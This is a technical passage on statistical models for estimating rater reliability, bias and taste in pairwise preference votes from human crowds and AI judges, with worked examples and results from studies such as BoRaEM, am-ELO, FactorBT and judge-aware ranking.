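If the quality scores were known, estimating each rater's reliability would be easy, and known reliabilities would make the scores easy to estimate. Since both are unknown, most methods alternate between them. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this for the slope model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. It starts by giving every rater a reliability of 0.8 and then repeats three steps:

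1. For each vote, compute the current log-odds t = β(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and loser. Then compute c = tanh(t/2)/(2t), or 1/4 if t is 0. This number allows a parabola to stand in for the logistic curve in the next two steps. The peak of a parabola has a simple formula, while the logistic version would need a slower search.
2. Hold the scores fixed and update each rater. With d = r_w − r_l for each of the rater's votes, the new reliability is β = Σd / (2Σcd²).
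3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and update the scores. Each vote proposes that the winner should score 1/(2βc) more than the loser, and the algorithm finds the scores that best reconcile all these proposals, giving each one a weight of β²c.

The algorithm alternates between steps 2 and 3 several times before returning to step 1. It also centres the scores on zero and fixes their spread. It stops when further rounds barely improve the fit.

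Suppose a rater has judged four pairs, each with a current gap of 1, and chosen the higher-scoring response three times. Then Σd is 3 − 1 = 2. With β = 0.8, c is 0.237 for every vote, so the new β is 2/(2 × 4 × 0.237) = 1.05. If the rater had split the votes evenly, Σd and the new β would both be 0. With only one vote for the higher-scoring response, the new β would be negative. In step 3, a win awarded by a rater with negative β lowers the winner's score, so a consistently contrary rater still supplies useful information.

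The weights in step 3 discount votes from poor raters. On closely matched pairs, where c is about 1/4 for everyone, a vote from a rater with β = 0.5 gets a quarter of the weight of a vote from a rater with β = 1. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses several of these models to combine human judgments and describes the same effect, in which the fit discounts the nearly random votes of raters with very low precision.

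Four votes are weak evidence, so BoRaEM includes a prior that pulls each β towards zero. In the example, it reduces the estimate from 1.05 to 0.51. A rater with the same record over 40 votes would get 0.95. A β of zero means random voting, so this prior keeps the estimated reliability of new raters low until they have cast more votes. Pulling the estimates towards the average reliability of all raters instead, as in partial pooling, would waste less information from good raters who have cast only a few votes.

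Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can still settle on a solution that isn't the best overall. Shejole and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this risk within each round, under narrow conditions. All scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the largest possible gap is 0.2, and at that gap even a rater with β = 1 picks the better response only 55% of the time. The theorem also requires that no rater's comparisons form a loop (such as A with B, B with C and C with A) and that raters and items are matched at random. Preference votes are often much more one-sided than 55 to 45, so evidence that BoRaEM works on such data has to come from experiments.

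### Gains on real and contaminated crowds

Shejole and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of votes that could be checked against independent answers. In the larger set, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of face photographs, choosing the older person each time, and the answers came from the people's real ages. In the smaller set, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, and the answers came from standard reading levels. The table gives the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

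| Method | Form of unreliability | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | None | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | Reversed votes | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HTCV | Slope, normal curve | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| HBTL | Slope, logistic curve | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | Slope, logistic curve | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modelling reliability improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on the face-age data. The data collectors had already removed bad workers, using pairs with large age differences as test questions, so there was little unreliability left to correct. The gains were between 1.3 and 2.0 points on the reading passages, for which there is no record of such screening. Crowd-BT did best on the passages, as we would expect if some workers clicked carelessly even on easy pairs, but it beat BoRaEM by only 0.4 points on one small dataset.

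BoRaEM and HBTL fit the same formula and, as expected, their accuracies are almost identical. BoRaEM's practical advantage is speed. It took 7 seconds on the face data, compared with 83 for HBTL and 138 for Crowd-BT.

The differences were much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data. Some spammers chose at random, others always favoured one side of the screen, and others deliberately reversed their votes. At the highest level, spammers made up 44.4% of the crowd. Plain Bradley–Terry's agreement with the true order fell substantially, while BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT.

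A calculation explains the contrast. Suppose that the five real workers are fully reliable and the four spammers reverse their votes. At a gap of 1, the better item then wins 53% of the pooled votes instead of 73%. Plain Bradley–Terry has to estimate the ranking from this small majority, while a model that identifies the spammers can reverse their votes again and recover nearly all of the lost information. If the spammers instead vote at random, the better item wins 63% of the pooled votes. Identifying the spammers then helps less because their votes contain no information.

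Estimating reliability can also make results worse. In simulations with no reversed raters, Shejole and colleagues found that plain Bradley–Terry did better than the reliability models when votes were scarce, because each extra parameter adds error. One of these settings had 2,000 votes from 500 raters, or four votes each. Even if the scores were known exactly and the two scores in every pair differed by 1, a β of 1 estimated from four votes would have a standard error of about 1.1. The standard error would be 0.5 with 19 votes (the average for the reading passages) and 0.2 with 100.

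### Few votes per visitor in Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards collect very few votes per person. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 13,000 IP addresses, an average of fewer than three votes each. They kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 raters and 4,321 votes (13% of the total) on 20 generators.

am-ELO fits the slope model to all the votes at once. Compared with the same procedure without rater reliabilities, which is ordinary Bradley–Terry, it raised the AUROC (reported as AUC) for predicting votes from 0.750 to 0.758. This improvement is small, roughly the size of the reported variation in each figure (about ±0.007). The result also applies only to unusually active visitors. Individual reliabilities would be almost pure noise for the visitors who cast the 87% of votes that the filter removed.

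Liu and colleagues then altered the votes of some raters, never more than half of them, to imitate bad raters in four ways:

- "Flip" reversed every win.
- "Equal" turned every vote into a tie.
- "Random" turned each win into either a tie or a loss with equal probability.
- "Mixed" chose one of the other three at random for each vote.

The "equal" condition hardly changed any method's ranking. In the other conditions, the inconsistency between rankings before and after the change was about 30% as large with am-ELO as with methods that don't estimate reliability. Am-ELO's reliability estimates also identified the altered raters. Flagging raters with a reliability below zero gave an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 90%, and raising the threshold to 0.005 increased the score to as much as 95%.

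These detection rates probably overstate how often real spammers would be caught. The "random" alteration never leaves a win in place, so it pushes a rater's reliability below zero, where it is easy to spot. Someone who truly clicked at random would have a reliability near zero, above or below it by chance, and would be harder to distinguish from a mediocre but honest rater.

In any signed slope model, reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves each predicted vote unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. When Liu and colleagues ran the fit from five random starting points without fixing the scale, two runs produced one ranking and the other three produced its exact reverse. They solved this by requiring the reliabilities to sum to 1, which amounts to assuming that responsible raters outweigh contrary ones.

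### Panels of AI judges

AI judges avoid the shortage of votes because a developer can ask each one for thousands. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) fitted the slope model to votes from 18 judges on 45 generators in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They say AI judges rarely vote against quality on purpose but differ in how well they detect small differences. Their model therefore allows only positive reliabilities, unlike Crowd-BT, which also allows for reversed votes.

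The estimates varied widely. In a panel of eight judges, kimi-k2-thinking-turbo had a reliability of 3.51, Mixtral-8x7B 0.45 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B only 0.05. With a quality gap of 0.5, these judges would choose the better response 85%, 56% and 51% of the time, respectively. The DeepSeek model almost always chose the first response in the OSCAR study, so its low reliability may reflect this preference for the first position rather than an inability to judge quality.

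Six of the eight judges in that panel were weak and two were strong. Xu and colleagues fitted plain Bradley–Terry and their own model to the panel's votes and compared both results with scores from the full dataset. Modelling reliability raised the rank correlation with those scores from 0.832 to 0.921. But the reference scores also came from their own model, so the comparison favours it.

Chatbot Arena provides a more independent test. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 generators using votes from ten AI judges, with and without judge reliabilities, and compared each ranking with one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 without reliabilities and 0.996 with them, which means the sum of squared differences in rank fell from 40 to 6. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, as in the human ranking, but it was effectively tied with Claude-v1, scoring 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725.

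They also argue that ignoring reliability makes a leaderboard's confidence intervals more misleading as votes accumulate. In simulations, the 95% intervals from plain Bradley–Terry contained the true scores less often as the data grew, while the judge-aware intervals stayed close to 95% coverage. This happens because votes pooled from judges of differing reliability do not follow a single logistic curve, so the plain Bradley–Terry scores remain slightly wrong even as more votes narrow the intervals around them.

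When judges and pairs are assigned uniformly at random, as in the simulations, the errors affect the distances between generators more than their order. A better generator has a higher expected win rate with every judge, so it would still rank higher with enough votes. The order is more likely to be wrong when weak judges see some generators more often than others.

Xu and colleagues also report that the judge-aware model gives narrower intervals on real data. On Chatbot Arena, for example, the average width is 0.264, compared with 0.278 for the plain model. This comparison is misleading because the two models use different scales: the judge-aware scores run from −0.58 to 0.73 and the plain ones from −0.82 to 1.11. The judge-aware intervals are wider relative to the distance between the best and worst generators, at 20% of that distance compared with 14%. Some of the extra width may come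 from uncertainty about the overall scale, which does not affect the ranking.

### Probabilities instead of votes

An open-weight judge can output its probability of preferring each response, which contains more information than a vote alone. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the slope model to these probabilities in a version called BT-σ. It divides every quality gap by a spread parameter σ_k for judge k, so 1/σ_k corresponds to β_k. The fit chooses the scores and spreads that bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the judges' output.

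Qian and colleagues used a panel of eight open-weight judges with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main test, SummEval, contains 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. People rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A second dataset, Topical-Chat, has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. Every judge compared every pair in both orders, and they averaged the two results to reduce position bias. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities rated in each dataset.

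| Method | Judges' output | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | Probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | Votes | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Crowd-BT | Votes | 0.484 | Not tested |
| BT-σ | Votes | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | Probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ | Probabilities | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Adding reliability improved the correlation by about 0.01 on SummEval, whether the input was votes or probabilities, and by slightly more on Topical-Chat. Qian and colleagues conclude that Crowd-BT's approach offers limited gains, but they compare it with methods that use probabilities. Given the same binary votes from SummEval, Crowd-BT and BT-σ did equally well, so these data don't favour either model of unreliability.

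Gemma-2-9B alone reached 0.504 on SummEval, so the weighted panel did no better overall than its best member, and it did worse on coherence (0.574 against 0.612). But a developer without human ratings would not know which judge to pick, and could use the estimated reliabilities as a rough guide. Across the eight judges, 1/σ_k correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge's own ranking matched the human ratings.

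The estimated reliability correlated more strongly (0.90) with self-consistency, measured by how rarely the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a loop, so judges that produce many of them fit the model poorly and get low reliabilities. However, a judge that produces no loops can still prefer the wrong summaries.

When judges give probabilities, the estimate also depends on their confidence. A judge that always gives the better response a probability of 60% when the gap is 1 has a reliability of 0.41, although it never gets the order wrong. If the developer converted its output to votes, the same judge would appear perfectly reliable. This matters if developers use 1/σ_k to decide which judges to keep.

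### Agreement with the consensus

None of these reliabilities directly measures whether a rater is right. In the slope model, the best estimate of β_k satisfies

Σ (r_i − r_j)(y − σ(β_k(r_i − r_j))) = 0,

where the sum covers rater k's votes, and y is 1 if the rater chose i and 0 if the rater chose j. The equation sets β_k so that the rater's predicted agreement with the fitted scores equals the actual agreement. The fitted scores come from the votes of all the raters, and nothing in the equation refers to the truth. Liu and colleagues prove a related result: if two raters judge the same pairs, the one with the higher reliability is the one whose votes agree more with the overall ranking. Xu and colleagues likewise caution that their parameter does not measure objective correctness.

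When most raters share a mistake, modelling reliability can increase confidence in the wrong result. Suppose that ten raters compare fluent but wrong answers with correct ones. Seven cannot check facts and choose the fluent answer 80% of the time, while three experts choose the correct answer 80% of the time. Pooling the votes gives the fluent answers 62% of them and an estimated lead of 0.49. If we instead fit the slope model with the majority's reliability set to 1, the experts get a reliability of −1, which reverses their votes, and the estimated lead of the fluent answers grows to 1.39. If the model allowed only positive reliabilities, it would ignore the experts' votes instead of reversing them, and the lead would again be 1.39.

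Decisive raters count for more in the consensus. Suppose one judge consistently gives 95% probability to the first of two candidate rankings, and three others each give 60% to the second. Compared with a coin flip, fitting the decisive judge improves the log-likelihood by 0.49 per comparison, while fitting the other three improves it by only 0.06 in total. If all reliabilities have to be positive, the consensus therefore matches the decisive judge's ranking. This helps if the judge is decisive because it is better informed, but does harm if it is merely overconfident. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without outside evidence, no method of this kind can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. The risk is greatest when judges share training data or habits.

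These models also have no term for prompt discrimination, so a rater who receives undiscriminating prompts will appear less reliable. Assigning prompts at random reduces the problem.

### Models with a hidden true answer

Some models assume that a correct answer exists and estimate it. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) assumes that each pair has one true order, which a classifier predicts from the items' features, and that each rater reverses that order with a fixed personal probability. In Crowd-BT, by contrast, even two perfectly reliable raters can disagree about a close pair, because each vote is a fresh draw from the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

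The calculation combines the classifier's prediction with the votes. Suppose that the features give A a 60% chance of being better than B. One rater with a flip probability of 0.1 votes for A, and two raters with flip probabilities of 0.4 vote for B. The odds in favour of A are then

(0.6/0.4) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 6,

or 86%, although most of the votes went to B. The algorithm uses such probabilities to re-estimate the flip rates and the classifier, then repeats the process. In a second version, the flip probability can also vary from pair to pair.

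*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) applies educational test theory in the same way. The raters are the test-takers, the items to label are the questions, and there is no answer key. The chance that a rater labels an item correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is now the rater's ability and b is how hard the item is to label. Difficulty does not cancel here, because the equation predicts whether a rater is right rather than which of two responses wins.

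An older model called GLAD replaces this expression with ability multiplied by a positive number that is larger for easier items. If that number is the size of the quality gap, GLAD gives the same probability of a correct vote as the slope model. In GLAD, a harder item brings a skilled rater closer to guessing, whereas in the test-theory version a hard enough item makes every rater likely to be wrong, as can happen with a trick question. The three-parameter model adds a lower limit on the chance of a correct label to account for lucky guesses. If that limit is under 50%, a hard enough item still makes every rater more likely to be wrong than right.

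Wullschleger and colleagues tested these models on six sets of crowd labels for images, music and text, all with expert answers. The algorithm starts from the majority vote, estimates the traits of the raters and items, and uses them to revise the estimate of each answer. In five of the six datasets, the rater abilities estimated without the expert answers closely matched those estimated with them. Difficulty estimates were less dependable, and the discrimination and guessing parameters were even harder to recover. The test-theory models gave the most accurate labels on four of the six datasets, but beat the next-best method only by small margins.

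These results show that agreement can be a good substitute for correctness when questions have definite answers and most raters know them. Majority vote alone was right for 70% to 99% of the items in these datasets. The models still depend on that majority, because reversing every label and every ability can produce equally good predictions, and starting from the majority vote selects one of the two solutions. Wullschleger and colleagues also warn that ability estimates may penalise people who hold valid minority views. There may be no true answer to recover when raters choose between two poems.

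A developer could connect reliability to correctness by mixing in some pairs where one response is verifiably right, such as maths solutions, and estimating each rater's β from those pairs alone. Crowdsourcing platforms already use test questions to screen workers, though Shejole and colleagues note that such questions are costly and often unavailable. In the example with the three experts, factual test questions would show that the majority was wrong. The resulting reliabilities would describe performance on questions like the test questions, and a rater who checks arithmetic well may still judge prose poorly.

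## Rater bias, differing tastes and shared errors

A rater's votes may depart from the shared quality scale because the rater is careless, favours certain generators, or has consistent tastes that most raters do not share. Any of these can lower the rater's reliability β, so a low β does not identify the cause. β also does not show whether several raters make the same mistakes on the same pairs.

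### Severity

Severity matters when raters mark one response at a time. Educational testers adjust for it with the many-facet Rasch model, which extends Rasch's model from right-or-wrong answers to rating scales. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the form

log(P_c / P_{c−1}) = r − δ − ρ_k − τ_kc.

P_c is the probability that rater k puts the response in category c, such as "good", and P_{c−1} is the probability of the category just below, such as "fair". r is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ_k is the rater's severity. The threshold τ_kc is where rater k draws the line between the two categories. A rater with widely spaced thresholds mostly uses the middle of the scale, which is called centrality.

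If δ and τ are 0 and raters choose only between "good" and "fair", a severe rater (ρ = 1) rates a response of quality 1 "good" 50% of the time. A lenient rater (ρ = −1) rates a response of quality 0.5 "good" 82% of the time, so the worse response looks better.

If one rater compares the two responses instead, severity cancels:

(r_1 − ρ_k) − (r_2 − ρ_k) = r_1 − r_2.

A rater of any severity would then choose the better response 62% of the time. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes severity in its model of ratings but not in its model of comparisons. For this reason, a developer who turns ratings into preference pairs should take both ratings in a pair from the same rater. Even then, a lenient rater may give both responses the top mark, which leaves no preference to record.

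Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings from an early OpenAI project on summarising news articles. Fifteen raters scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers. The 6,312 ratings covered coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality on seven-point scales. Raters who scored the same summary agreed modestly, and weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe.

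T5, which had learned from human-written summaries, had the highest average rating of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. This change is hard to attribute to rater severity, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged. A constant severity should therefore have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also could not estimate a version of the statistical model that included all the sources, so they fitted it to each source separately, and the 19 resulting scales may not have the same zero point. They describe their work as a proof of concept.

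AI raters differ in severity too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models ten questions about how hateful a social media comment was. They placed the answers on a scale already built from 11,143 people's labels of 50,070 comments. Severity here means reluctance to choose answers that rate a comment as more hateful, and all nine models were less severe than the median person. Across a larger set of 33 models, severity rose with general capability (r = 0.52). Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe, dividing their odds of choosing the next more hateful rating by 1.31 to 1.84.

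These models' severity also depended on the group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated an adjustment for each combination of nine models and 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most of them flagged comments about gay people less readily. If one of these models had to choose the more hateful of two comments about different groups, its adjustments for the two groups would not cancel.

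### Bias towards groups

A model called BARP (Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons) represents this kind of bias in votes:

P(i beats j for rater k) = σ(r_i − r_j + λ_k(G_i − G_j)).

G is 1 for items in a chosen group and 0 for all others, and λ_k is rater k's bias towards the group. A rater with λ = 1 prefers an item in the group to an equally good item outside it 73% of the time. The bias has no effect on a comparison between two items in the group. In preference data, the group could be all the generators from one developer.

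An analyst can estimate from votes how the raters' biases differ, but not their average bias. Adding 1 to every λ and subtracting 1 from the quality of every item in the group leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a bias shared equally by all raters can't be distinguished from higher quality in the group's items. The analyst therefore has to assume an average, such as zero. Zero was roughly right in BARP's simulations, where the biases were spread evenly between −5 and 5.

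The same ambiguity affects estimates of whether AI judges favour models from their own developer. Katoch and colleagues fitted a model to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and estimated this bias at 0.411, which would give a model from GPT-4's developer 60% of the votes against an equally good rival. But judgments from GPT-4 alone cannot show whether it favours these models or they are better, so the estimate depends on the penalties used in the fit.

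### Votes that ignore quality

In BARP, a large enough difference in quality outweighs the bias. FactorBT, the extension of Crowd-BT, instead treats some votes as ignoring quality altogether:

P(i beats j for rater k) = q_k σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − q_k) σ(h_k·x).

Here q_k is the share of rater k's votes that follow quality, x lists irrelevant features of the comparison, such as which response is on the left, and h_k describes how strongly the rater reacts to them. The table compares this model with an additive bias, the form used by BARP and OSCAR. Both columns describe a rater who chooses the left-hand response 70% of the time when the two are equally good. In the FactorBT column, the rater follows quality in 60% of votes and picks the left-hand response in the other 40%.

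| Quality lead of the right-hand response | Right-hand response wins, FactorBT | Right-hand response wins, additive bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 53% | 76% |
| 5 | 60% | 98% |

FactorBT suits a rater who sometimes clicks without reading, and the additive form suits one who reads both responses but favors the one on the left. Crowd-BT fits neither rater well. If the order is random, a rater who always chooses the left response agrees with the quality ranking about half the time, so Crowd-BT estimates q near 0.5 and treats that rater's votes as random.

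*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* tests FactorBT on the reading passages from the previous section, adding simulated workers who always chose the first passage. FactorBT was the only method in that paper whose accuracy stayed stable as the number of simulated workers rose to match the number of real ones. It was also the most accurate before any were added, which suggests that some real workers tended to choose by position.

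FactorBT's advantage was less clear when raters had two biases. In another test, workers compared pages of search results from Yandex and Google, and the researchers knew which page was better. They added simulated workers, half of whom always chose the left page and half of whom always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both identified the better search engine, but Crowd-BT's estimates were more stable. Individual biases are also hard to estimate from few votes. In a simulation with 40 votes per worker, the estimated item scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores, but the workers' estimated reactions to irrelevant features had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true reactions.

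### Noise and taste

A rater can also disagree with the majority because of a stable preference. Suppose most raters like detailed answers and one prefers concise ones. Half of the pairs differ mainly in length, and this rater agrees with the majority on 10% of those and 90% of the rest. Overall agreement is 50%, the same as for someone who votes at random. A model with a single quality scale would therefore estimate a β near 0 for both this rater and the random voter, and give almost no weight to either.

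Showing the same pairs twice distinguishes the rater who prefers concise answers from the one who votes at random. A rater who picks the concise answer 90% of the time would repeat a vote with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for the random voter. With 100 repeated pairs, the difference would be far larger than chance could explain. The responses have to swap positions on the second showing, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent.

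Human votes seem to reflect a good deal of instability as well as taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people scored responses to ordinary and safety-related questions. It finds large inconsistencies between the scores that the same person gave on prompts with similar meanings. The typical annotator was routinely inconsistent, so removing a few unreliable people would not eliminate the problem. Some of the changes may reflect real differences between the prompts, so asking the same question twice is a cleaner test of instability.

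Repeating a comparison shows whether a rater's preference is stable, but not what the rater prefers. To estimate that, a model needs to allow raters to differ in their preferences as well as in how consistently they vote.

### Separate tastes for each judge

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a taste term to the slope model of reliability. In the notation used here, their model is

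P(i beats j for rater k) = σ(β_k(θ_i − θ_j) + t_k·(v_i − v_j)).

The first part is the slope model. In the second part, v_i is generator i's position on one or more dimensions of taste, and t_k is how much rater k likes each dimension. One dimension might contrast terse generators with polished ones, for example. The model estimates these dimensions from the votes and does not label them.

Without further rules, many different divisions between quality and taste would fit the same votes. Yu and colleagues require the reliabilities to average 1 and the tastes to average 0 across raters. They also require the taste dimensions to be uncorrelated with θ across generators. θ is then the average of the scores the individual raters would give.

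They illustrate the model with three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert and two generalists score them as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Each generalist | −0.50 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Average (θ) | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time and each of the two generalists does so 15% of the time, so A wins only 31% of the pooled votes. More votes would only raise the probability that the pooled model assigns to B being better. All three raters have β = 1, so the slope model cannot represent their disagreement. The model with tastes can represent the expert's preference for A, but its consensus still ranks B first. Because the generalists' preference is stronger, A would lead on average only if experts outnumbered generalists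 by more than 3.5 to 1. People who use the scores still have to decide whose judgment should count.

In a simulation of hidden expertise, six of nine judges were reliable only on maths and three only on code, and no method had data on the subject of each comparison. The model with tastes recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for the slope model and none for plain Bradley–Terry.

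Yu and colleagues also tested it on four datasets with several judges. The table gives the share of withheld votes that each method predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Plain Bradley–Terry | Reliability only | Reliability and taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| MT-Bench | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| In-house | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Reliability alone hardly changes accuracy because, unless β is negative, the model predicts the same winner for every judge. The taste term lets predictions differ between judges, and the gains of 6 to 8 points on the public datasets show that their disagreements are partly systematic. Some of what the model attributes to taste could be position bias, which it doesn't include. Katoch and colleagues note that in the MT-Bench data claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first. A judge who tends to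 choose the second response would therefore seem to have a taste for claude-v1.

The consensus ranking is less robust than the predictions. Yu and colleagues added a source that always favoured one cluster of generators and supplied about as many comparisons as all the real judges together. The new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.62 on UltraFeedback, but only 0.23 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on Chatbot Arena. On the in-house data it was −0.33, about the same as for the simpler models. Estimating tastes reduced the distortion on the public datasets but did not prevent it.

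The model can still help to identify unusual judges. On Chatbot Arena, GLM-4.5-Air followed the consensus unusually strongly but also had unusually strong tastes of its own. A single reliability score would have made it look like one of the best judges. Estimating tastes takes many votes from each judge, ideally on comparisons that link all the generators, so the model suits AI judges better than visitors who vote only occasionally.

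### Judges that make the same mistakes

Most reliability models assume that, given the quality of the responses, each rater's errors are independent of the others'. AI judges often violate this assumption. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the effect with a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, their votes contain as much information as

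k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine judges with φ = 0 supply nine, and nine with φ = 1 supply only one.

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers as judges on four datasets. Three datasets tested reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and used the most common answer among 100 people as the standard. The fourth was RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses and the better one is known. Each test used 1,000 items. To predict how accurate the panel would be if the judges' errors were independent, Kohli simulated each judge's votes separately from that judge's error rates. The simulations for the three reasoning datasets also allowed for how much people disagreed about each item.

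| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority accuracy | Predicted if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so even an unlimited number of judges would supply only about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.391). When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

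Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The most correlated pair on MNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, and a panel with one judge per developer had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Better weighting did not solve the problem either. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors without an answer key, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the simple majority vote. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so no set of positive weights could recover the right answer on those items.

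Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The lowest figure in the table was for RewardBench, whose questions have definite answers.

Human disagreement may also be a poor guide to what AI judges find difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to 17 AI judges' and eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries. It measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion departed from the models' predictions. The sizes of these departures correlated at only 0.145 between people and AI judges. AI judges may therefore share difficulties that Kohli's adjustment misses. Such shared difficulties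 would help explain why the judges' errors coincide, but the panel would still contain only about two effective votes.

Correlated errors also make estimates of generator quality overconfident. If a model treats nine judges' votes as independent when they are equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, its standard errors are too small by a factor of √(9/2.18), or about 2. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Resampling whole prompts instead of single votes can correct the interval's width because it keeps the judges' votes on each prompt together, but it does not correct a bias that all the judges share.

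### Replacing one judge with another

Developers without human labels sometimes check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this practice using hypotheses and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Five AI judges from three companies compared the responses in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, seeing each pair in both orders. The battles covered nine generators in 33 pairings, and each battle had one human vote.

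The table compares each judge's results with the human votes. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical. The last column shows how many times the judge reached a statistically significant conclusion on the 23 pairings with a clear human winner, and how many of those conclusions matched the human one.

| Judge | Kendall's τ with human ranking | Conclusions matching the human one |
|---|---|---|
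| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than Haiku did. These larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but Han and Kim did not test this. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results.

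Part of the disagreement came from systematic tastes. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured generators from their own companies more than voters did, while Haiku favoured its own company's less. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's generators. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not remove these preferences. With up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Opus failed to reproduce the human winner reliably in 8 of the 23 pairings, and Luna failed in 16. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce it reliably in 22 of the 23.

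Comparing two judges was useful mainly for filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Luna reached the same conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairings (35%), and seven of those eight matched the human conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including one that both got wrong, so checking one against the other added nothing. Without human votes, a developer could not tell whether comparing two judges was filtering out mistakes or adding nothing.

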